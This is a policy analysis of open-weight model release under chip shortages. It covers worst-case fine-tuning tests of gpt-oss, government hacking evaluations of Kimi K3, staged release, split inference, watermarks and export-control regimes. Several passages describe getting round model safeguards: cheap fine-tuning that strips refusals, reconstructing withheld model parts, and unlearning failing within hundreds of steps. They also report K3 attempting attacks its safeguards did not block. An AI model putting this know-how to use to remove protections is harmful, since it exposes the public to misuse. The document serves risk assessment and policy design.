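If people who modify a model can remove its safeguards, the developer needs to know what the model could do without them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI published it in August 2025. They trained one version, with web access, on biological tasks related to creating threats. They trained another to write and run code in hacking competitions, where the aim is to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

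They compared the results with OpenAI's closed models and other companies' open ones. Wallace said the modified versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level of dangerous ability at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, the modified gpt-oss did slightly better than existing open models.

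OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the company's advanced training methods had not brought gpt-oss-120b to the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. In the model's documentation, OpenAI also compared it with models people could already download, and concluded that publishing it would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to the modified gpt-oss without any special training.

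METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and had access to an early draft of the paper. It did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. That decision remained with OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

Wallace called the result a rough upper bound on possible harm. It is rough partly because other people can keep improving the model after publication, with better data or with tools that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. The result also depends on the attacker the testers assume. A test that assumes an amateur working alone for a week could give a very different result from one that assumes a state laboratory with two years. Zhang proposes that developers describe the assumed attacker in advance under six headings, including technical skill, money and time.

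In early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model apart from OpenAI's whose developer had reported such tests before release. One reason may be the computing power the tests require. Training a model normally takes several times as much memory as running it, and Kimi K3 is more than 20 times the size of gpt-oss-120b. A developer that already turns customers away would have to divert chips from serving customers or training its next model to build a dangerous version that it never intends to sell.

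### Independent tests of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4

Governments can do some of this testing. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability while Moonshot was still the only host. They published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

In one test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target's computer. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

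The other test used a simulated company network with about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result suggests that K3 could attack small, poorly protected systems once someone had given it initial access.

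K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary users would face those safeguards, so for them the practical gap between K3 and the stronger American models was smaller than the gap in scores. Tamper resistance would do little to prevent people from using K3 for hacking if the unmodified model already helps with it.

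The institutes ran only a selection of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, but they did not say whether limited capacity was the reason. Their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on the first test alone, which makes it less certain. They do not describe any attempt to train K3 further, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, so their scores are not a worst case.

Publication made independent testing of K3 easier, but tests that begin after publication cannot change the decision to publish. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests that the security company ran on its own copy of K3. The model did well on short technical tasks and was especially good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. Running its own copy let Irregular test K3 without any filters that a host might add. Anzen Research, a little-known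 auditing group, found that the provider's filters, as well as the model, had affected some of its own results on K3's refusals.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April 2026, the month DeepSeek published it. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models in overall ability. The estimate helps in judging marginal risk, but an average across many subjects can hide a smaller gap in a dangerous subject.

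### Staged release and Kimi K3's eleven days

While a model is available only as a hosted service, its developer can learn things that laboratory tests miss, such as what people ask for, which requests get past the safeguards and whether anyone finds an unexpected use. Outside testers can examine the model too. If something goes wrong, the developer can still improve the safeguards or keep the weights private.

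Moonshot hosted K3 for eleven days before releasing the weights, but it paused new consumer subscriptions three days after the launch. For the rest of that period, it could observe mainly existing customers, many of whom had signed up before K3 existed. The compute shortage therefore left Moonshot with fewer users to observe, and made them less typical of the people who would later download the model or use it through another host.

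The size of the sample matters most for rare misuse. Suppose that one new account in 10,000 uses the model for a certain kind of fraud, and that the developer recognises every case. The probability that it sees none among *N* accounts is approximately

e^(−*N*/10,000).

Suppose one in 10,000 new accounts is used for fraud and a developer detects every case. With 100,000 new accounts, the developer would expect ten cases and almost certainly see at least one. If a compute shortage limits it to 10,000 new accounts, it would expect one case and have a 37 percent chance of seeing none. Finding no fraud in the smaller sample would still be compatible with a true rate of about three in 10,000. Real detection is much less reliable, so a developer would need a larger sample.

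Rationing may also lead people with small quotas to avoid long agent tasks, which are among the uses that most need watching. Some dangerous users will not use the hosted model at all, since anyone who knows that the weights will be public in eleven days can wait and avoid being seen. A longer hosted period, or one without an announced end, would make waiting less attractive.

Casper and colleagues point out that a developer could also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers during this period, and watch what they try to turn it into. This would give a better idea of what people will do with the weights than ordinary conversations do. But fine-tuning needs chips for training as well as inference, which a company in Moonshot's position could hardly spare.

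Moonshot had also publicly promised to release the weights by a fixed date. If it had discovered a serious problem on the tenth day, it could have kept the model private only by breaking that promise. Zhipu made publication of GLM-5.3 depend more on the results of testing, since it planned to release the weights only after its security partners had finished their evaluation. This approach also needs fewer chips at the start, because a few expert teams send far fewer requests than the public. These teams can find out what a model is able to do, but their tests are a poor guide to what millions of people will try. A developer short of chips can therefore test a model's capabilities properly but may have to accept weaker testing of how the public will use it.

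The delay itself doesn't necessarily cost such a developer much income. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company with capacity for 3 trillion tokens a day earned slightly more before publication than after. The delay mostly hurts the customers it turns away, who have to wait until other companies can host the model.

### Split inference and hardware locking

Some methods let a developer distribute most of a model while keeping some control. In split inference, the user runs part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its own servers. The user's computer must contact those servers for every token, so the developer can refuse service to a particular customer or switch the model off.

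Split inference could also save a developer chips. If the developer ran only a tenth of the model's calculations, the same chips could in principle support about ten times as many tokens as full hosting. But the constant communication would slow answers down. If each token required a 50-millisecond exchange, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 50 seconds longer. The developer would also still need more chips as use grew, which it would not if it published the model.

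The control works only while the missing part stays secret. Users can try to reconstruct it from the data passed back and forth, which Casper and colleagues report is easy when the hidden part is small. Hiding a larger part is probably safer but increases the cost of hosting. Nobody yet knows how much of a large language model a developer would have to withhold.

Hardware locking ties a model to approved chips, which check that they are allowed to run it. This could let many companies host a model while preventing anyone from copying it to an unapproved machine. However, it requires special secure hardware. A developer that publishes because it lacks chips wants other companies to use whatever chips they already have, and a stricter lock would exclude more of them.

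Encryption is another possible safeguard in theory, since some methods let a computer run a model without decrypting it. But existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, and K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

Casper and colleagues do not count any of these methods as open-weight release, because users cannot run the whole model on their own. They suggest using the methods as a stage before full publication, though the protection ends once the complete weights are public.

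### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark or fingerprint can help investigators trace a model but does not stop anyone from using it. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's writing, such as a slight preference for certain words. The developer's software can add this pattern to every answer from a hosted model, but users who run the model themselves can turn that software off.

A developer can instead build a mark into the weights, for example by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question or by adding a faint pattern to the weights' values. Other methods need no mark and instead compare the weights of two models statistically to test whether one descends from the other. Tse and colleagues accept that people can defeat both approaches with some effort, but think these approaches still make anonymous misuse harder.

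These methods are probably most useful for enforcing licences. Moonshot could ask a model a secret question to check whether a company that claims to sell its own model is selling K3. The methods would help much less after a crime. A mark in a fraudulent message may show which model wrote it, but everyone who downloads a public model gets the same file, so the mark cannot identify the user. A developer that licensed its weights privately could give each host a copy with a different mark, and might then learn which host had leaked the weights.

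Cryptographic records of training could let a developer prove that it trained a model in a certain way, and might one day let it prove that it filtered the data. At present, customers and governments have to trust what the developer tells them.

### Costs and durability compared

Whether a safeguard holds depends on who is trying to remove it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources similar to those of the model's developer. A safeguard that stops only the first two groups may not protect the public for long, because a professional team can remove it once and share the altered model with everyone. The table therefore shows how well each measure holds up against a professional team.

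| Measure | Cost to a developer short of chips | Against a professional team |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Under 1 percent of training compute in *Deep Ignorance*, but correcting a mistake can mean training the model again | Slows relearning; suitable data may cost more than the compute |
| Suppression during pretraining | About 2 percent more training steps | Slows relearning more than filtering; tested only on small models |
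| Refusal training and unlearning | Small compared with pretraining | Fails after at most several hundred steps in independent tests |
| Worst-case testing | Chips to train and run dangerous versions | Cannot stop the team, but estimates what it could achieve |
| Staged release | Enough capacity to serve a useful sample of customers | Holds until the weights are public |
| Split inference | Chips for part of every answer | Holds while the missing part stays secret |
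| Hardware locking | Fewer outside chips can run the model | Holds while the hardware is secure; unproven for large models |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | Little | Traces copies until the team removes the mark |

Filtering the training data gives the most protection for its cost, particularly for a developer with few chips, but it has to be chosen before training begins. A company that expects to host its model may see less need to filter, because it can block dangerous requests with classifiers and ban the people who send them. If demand then exceeds its capacity and it decides to publish, the released weights will not include the classifiers, and it will be too late to filter the data the model learned from. The company would have to train a new model with chips it is already short of, or publish with safeguards that a professional team can remove cheaply. A shortage is therefore more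 dangerous when it changes a company's plans after training than when the company expected it from the start.

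## What governments have proposed, and the effect of chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow the training of strong models there. If the restrictions also leave Chinese developers unable to serve their customers, they may encourage those developers to publish their models' weights, which ends most control over how people use the models.

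### Chip controls and the decision to publish

In the earlier invented example, publishing the model cost the developer $5.5 million a day when it had capacity for 10 trillion tokens a day, but only $0.1 million a day when it had capacity for 3 trillion. Export controls that hold a developer at the lower capacity would therefore remove most of its commercial reason to keep the model closed.

Chip controls may also encourage developers to publish their models even when they have enough chips to serve everyone. Cheung and Wang argue that China cannot match American spending on hardware, so its companies publish models and let developers around the world improve them. Publication also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their products to the strongest Chinese models. They need the help, since DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

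One reply is that chip controls also slow training, so developers publish weaker models or publish later. Commey accepts that controls may do this, but points out that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

Whether controls make unmonitored models more or less available therefore depends on the length of the delay and on how much the shortage changes developers' decisions. Suppose a developer publishes a model with probability *p*₁ under chip controls and *p*₀ without them, and that controls delay the model by *d* months. Over a period of *T* months, controls reduce the expected time for which people can download the model only if

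*d* > *T*(1 − *p*₀/*p*₁).

Over a 24-month period with a 90 percent chance of publication under controls, a delay of about three months is enough if the chance without controls would be 80 percent. If that chance would be only 30 percent, the delay has to exceed 16 months.

The company histories suggest that the two probabilities are fairly close, since Zhipu still planned to publish GLM-5.3 after a large increase in capacity and all three start-ups had other reasons to publish their models. The delay is harder to estimate. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026, but without export controls Chinese developers might have matched or overtaken American ones.

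A change in US policy could provide better evidence. According to Commey, the US government began in January 2026 to review sales of H200-class and weaker chips to eligible Chinese buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200's large memory makes it useful for answering requests. If Chinese developers get many of these chips and then start withholding their best weights, the shortage was probably helping to keep those models open.

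### China: talks, proposed tiers and a draft export catalogue

In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

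Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, proposed three tiers of control at a roundtable held by a Chinese court in May. Developers of basic open models would only have to file information with the government. Developers of strategic or frontier models would need a security assessment and would face export controls. Developers of core technology that affects national security would in principle not publish it, or would release it only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help someone make biological weapons.

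By August the government had not blocked any major open release, although Webster thinks it clearly could have. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change its mind, because anyone trying to reach a mass audience in China must pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration of biological misuse is more likely to. Officials may also expect American developers, who are ahead, to run into new dangers first. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little, since most people lack the chips to run the largest models at a threatening scale. This argument will weaken as compression improves and small models catch up.

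The government took its first formal step on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. A temporary registration rule took effect at once, requiring companies to tell the commerce ministry who will receive a listed technology, in which country and for what purpose before they transfer it abroad or license it for use there.

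A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, models with more than 2 trillion weights, and models among the ten most capable in the world. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported the account's description. Kimi K3 and Qwen4-Max both exceed the size limit. The table shows how the ministry would treat such a model, based on its explanation to the state news agency in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

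| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No export licence needed |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence, granted almost as soon as the developer reports the release |
| Runs the model abroad on its own cloud | Automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on another company's servers abroad | Export licence needed |
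| Has already published the weights | Outside the rules |

The draft would therefore make publication easier than private licensing. Alibaba would need an ordinary export licence to let an American cloud company host Qwen4-Max under a contract that kept the weights secret, but approval to publish the same weights would be nearly automatic. That could push a developer short of chips towards publication. But the draft's easier treatment of Chinese companies' own clouds abroad might help those that can get chips there to keep hosting their models.

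The commerce ministry says these different treatments reflect a tiered approach, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry's tiers are much milder than Chen's. A developer with a frontier model would report its release but would not have to pass a substantive security assessment first. The draft is stricter on some narrower technologies. It bans exports of AI systems that generate and mutate malicious code, and restricts exports of those that help find software vulnerabilities. General models such as K3 can also do some of this work, and the ministry's public explanation doesn't make clear how it would classify them. Companies also could not export models trained on what China calls "core data".

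So far, registration doesn't seem to have stopped open releases. The CCTV-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", though neither company immediately confirmed this. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days after the registration duty took effect, and by early December it was the strongest model anyone could download. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private in November, but the registration rule is unlikely to be the reason, because it makes publication nearly automatic.

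### United States: sanctions, procurement and hosting contracts

Cheung and Wang say the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It did not apply to models whose weights were already public, so a developer could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the weights. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply.

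In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). American companies need a licence to export certain goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List. By mid-October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

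Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not by itself stop Americans from downloading Kimi. If the shortage argument is right, the listing might give Moonshot another reason to publish. Sanctions that forbid business with the company would go further, since they could cut off its income from American hosts and customers.

Uren opposes an outright ban because Chinese open-weight models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful for security work, as they did at Hugging Face. But he expects governments to become less willing to tolerate powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove.

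Other measures apply to the people who use the models. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The following month, that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that American companies already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The chairmen compared this use to the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment. Another House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it.

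The report cites Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as companies that used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American open models that can compete.

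These recommendations address dependence on China and the risk of hidden flaws in Chinese models. They would do little about the fact that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, whether it is American or Chinese, and federal purchasing rules would not stop criminals from using it. If American developers publish stronger models to compete, the number of capable models that nobody monitors will grow.

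It is also uncertain whether the government could ban downloads. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who specialises in export controls, says it is unclear how courts would rule. He argues that a court might treat a downloaded model as exempt "information" rather than as a service or other transaction that the government can prohibit (Interconnected). The main US sanctions law exempts most information and informational material, such as books and films, from the president's emergency powers. Unlike books, weights also work as a tool, so a court could reach the opposite conclusion.

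A contract to host a model is easier to regulate. Because K3's licence requires most hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, an American host that wants to sell the model has to do business with a Chinese company. The Commerce Department can block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if it finds a risk to national security, but it has seldom done so. The Treasury could put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would make the contract illegal.

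The government could use this power to demand safeguards, for example by allowing contracts with Moonshot only if the host runs classifiers, keeps records and checks customers' identities. A complete ban would probably weaken control, because large American hosts would have to drop K3 or break its licence, while people could still run it themselves or use hosts abroad. Chinese developers could also give up the fees and choose licences that require no contract, which would end the US government's influence over the hosts.

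### European Union: the AI Act and developers abroad

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Its introductory text lists direct download as one way of doing so. Moonshot is therefore not exempt just because it is based in Beijing and publishes its weights on an American website.

Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*), though a developer can contest the presumption. The usual estimate is that training takes six calculations per token for each weight the model uses. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so by this estimate it would pass the threshold if Moonshot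 trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens.

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with attempts to break its safeguards, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also protect the model against theft, report serious incidents, and have a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. The Act doesn't forbid developers to publish such models. A developer that publishes one can test it beforehand, but has no direct way to learn about incidents on copies it does not run.

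A host outside the EU that sells access to an unmodified K3 would probably not count as the model's developer under the Act, so the duty to reduce systemic risk would stay with Moonshot. The host could still have duties as the supplier of a finished AI product. Someone who changes the model takes on the developer's duties only if the change is large. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the original training compute.

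Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than this. Retraining K3 on the 305 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 2 × 10²⁰ calculations, or 1/50,000 of 10²⁵. The person who makes a model dangerous can therefore avoid its developer's duties, although criminal law and other rules may still apply.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). These powers matter most to companies that want European customers. Moonshot has more to lose once it earns fees from hosts in Europe than if it only gave its model away.

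### Two analyses of restriction

Commey and Gomes both argue that restricting open-weight models can do less for safety than supporters of restrictions expect. Commey bases this on the model of unequal delays described earlier, while Gomes argues that restrictions move use to places where nobody can see it.

Commey assumes that skilled attackers can strip the safeguards from published weights, but that the safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the benefit to defenders by 13 percent. With these and other illustrative values, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access for 1.72 years and then publish. Immediate publication with safeguards is almost as good, and permanent control by the developer is clearly worse. Commey capped the early-access period at two years, so the figure of 1.72 is not a recommendation.

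Early access helps only if defenders put the model to use before attackers find a substitute and before everyone gets the weights. The probability that a typical defender manages this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which selected defenders deploy the model, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the early-access period in years. At Commey's values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, the probability is about 70 percent for a one-year period. For two weeks, the time Zhipu planned to give its security partners before publishing GLM-5.3, it is only about 9 percent. Two weeks may be enough to evaluate a model but is rarely enough to fix what it finds.

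The results depend on how much harm opportunistic criminals would do. Across Commey's 2,048 combinations of assumptions, control by the developer is best in 2.5 percent of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it is in the highest quarter. Nobody has measured this misuse, or the rates at which attackers and defenders find substitutes. The analysis doesn't explicitly include a shortage of chips at the developer. It assumes that controlled access reaches defenders only 18 percent as widely as publication does. A shortage would lower that share and strengthen the case for publication, while more serving capacity would raise the share.

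Gomes notes that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those countries offer AI chips in them. For many other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign provider. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels or to providers in countries with weaker rules.

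Most of the evidence for this comes from other kinds of restriction. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade controls on chips and workplace software, but they don't show how many would find another way to get a strong model if developers stopped publishing theirs. Weights are easier to copy than chips, but someone first has to release or steal them.

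Gomes also notes that researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's service, for less than $0.20. Keeping weights private does not prevent this attack. But a developer that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, test the altered model and shut it down, which it cannot do after publishing the weights.

As an alternative to restriction, Gomes proposes chips with built-in controls that would record large training runs and tie the most capable models to approved machines. Tying models to machines is hard to reconcile with openness, because nobody could freely copy and run them. The controls would take years to spread, since most would require new chips, and they would cover Huawei's chips only if China agreed.

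### Serving capacity in return for hosted release

If a shortage of chips does encourage developers to publish model weights, a government or cloud company could offer a developer serving capacity in return for keeping the weights private and hosting the model with safeguards.

None of the government measures described above includes such an exchange, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried one. Gomes suggests two related policies. Governments could restrict open models and subsidise access to monitored cloud services, but the subsidy would help AI users rather than developers. They could also allow wider chip exports if the chips contained safety controls, but that condition would apply to the hardware rather than to how a developer releases its model.

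In the invented example, raising a developer's capacity from 3 to 7 trillion tokens a day increases the cost of publishing from $0.1 million to $2.5 million a day, which would give the developer a strong commercial reason to keep its side of the bargain. Real capacity would be expensive, since a hundred of the 64-chip groups that Moonshot recommends for K3 would cost about $500 million a year at Runpod's price. But a Chinese developer may need permission to get chips more than it needs money, so the US government could offer conditional licences instead of a subsidy. It already has an export programme that gives approved foreign buyers easier access to certain goods if they accept monitoring.

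The chips would have to stay in a data centre run by an outside operator, because the developer could otherwise use them to train its next model. The operator could also check that the classifiers were running, and might reassure customers who distrust Chinese servers. Under China's draft rules, however, installing a restricted model on another company's servers abroad would require an ordinary export licence.

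A bigger weakness is that the deal binds only one developer. If Moonshot agreed to keep its next model private while DeepSeek and Zhipu kept publishing models nearly as strong, providing the capacity would improve safety very little. A government that offered the deal to all of them would give capacity to some companies for models they would have kept closed anyway, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, and would encourage others to threaten to publish their models to get chips. American officials would also have to help Chinese companies compete with American ones, and Chinese officials would have to let those companies depend on chips that the US government could take away.

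A temporary deal would be easier to agree on and test. A developer could receive six months of capacity in return for delaying publication by six months. It would serve more customers, learn more about how they use the model and have time to improve the safeguards before releasing the weights. Security teams would need access to a less restricted version during those months, for cases like the Hugging Face break-in.
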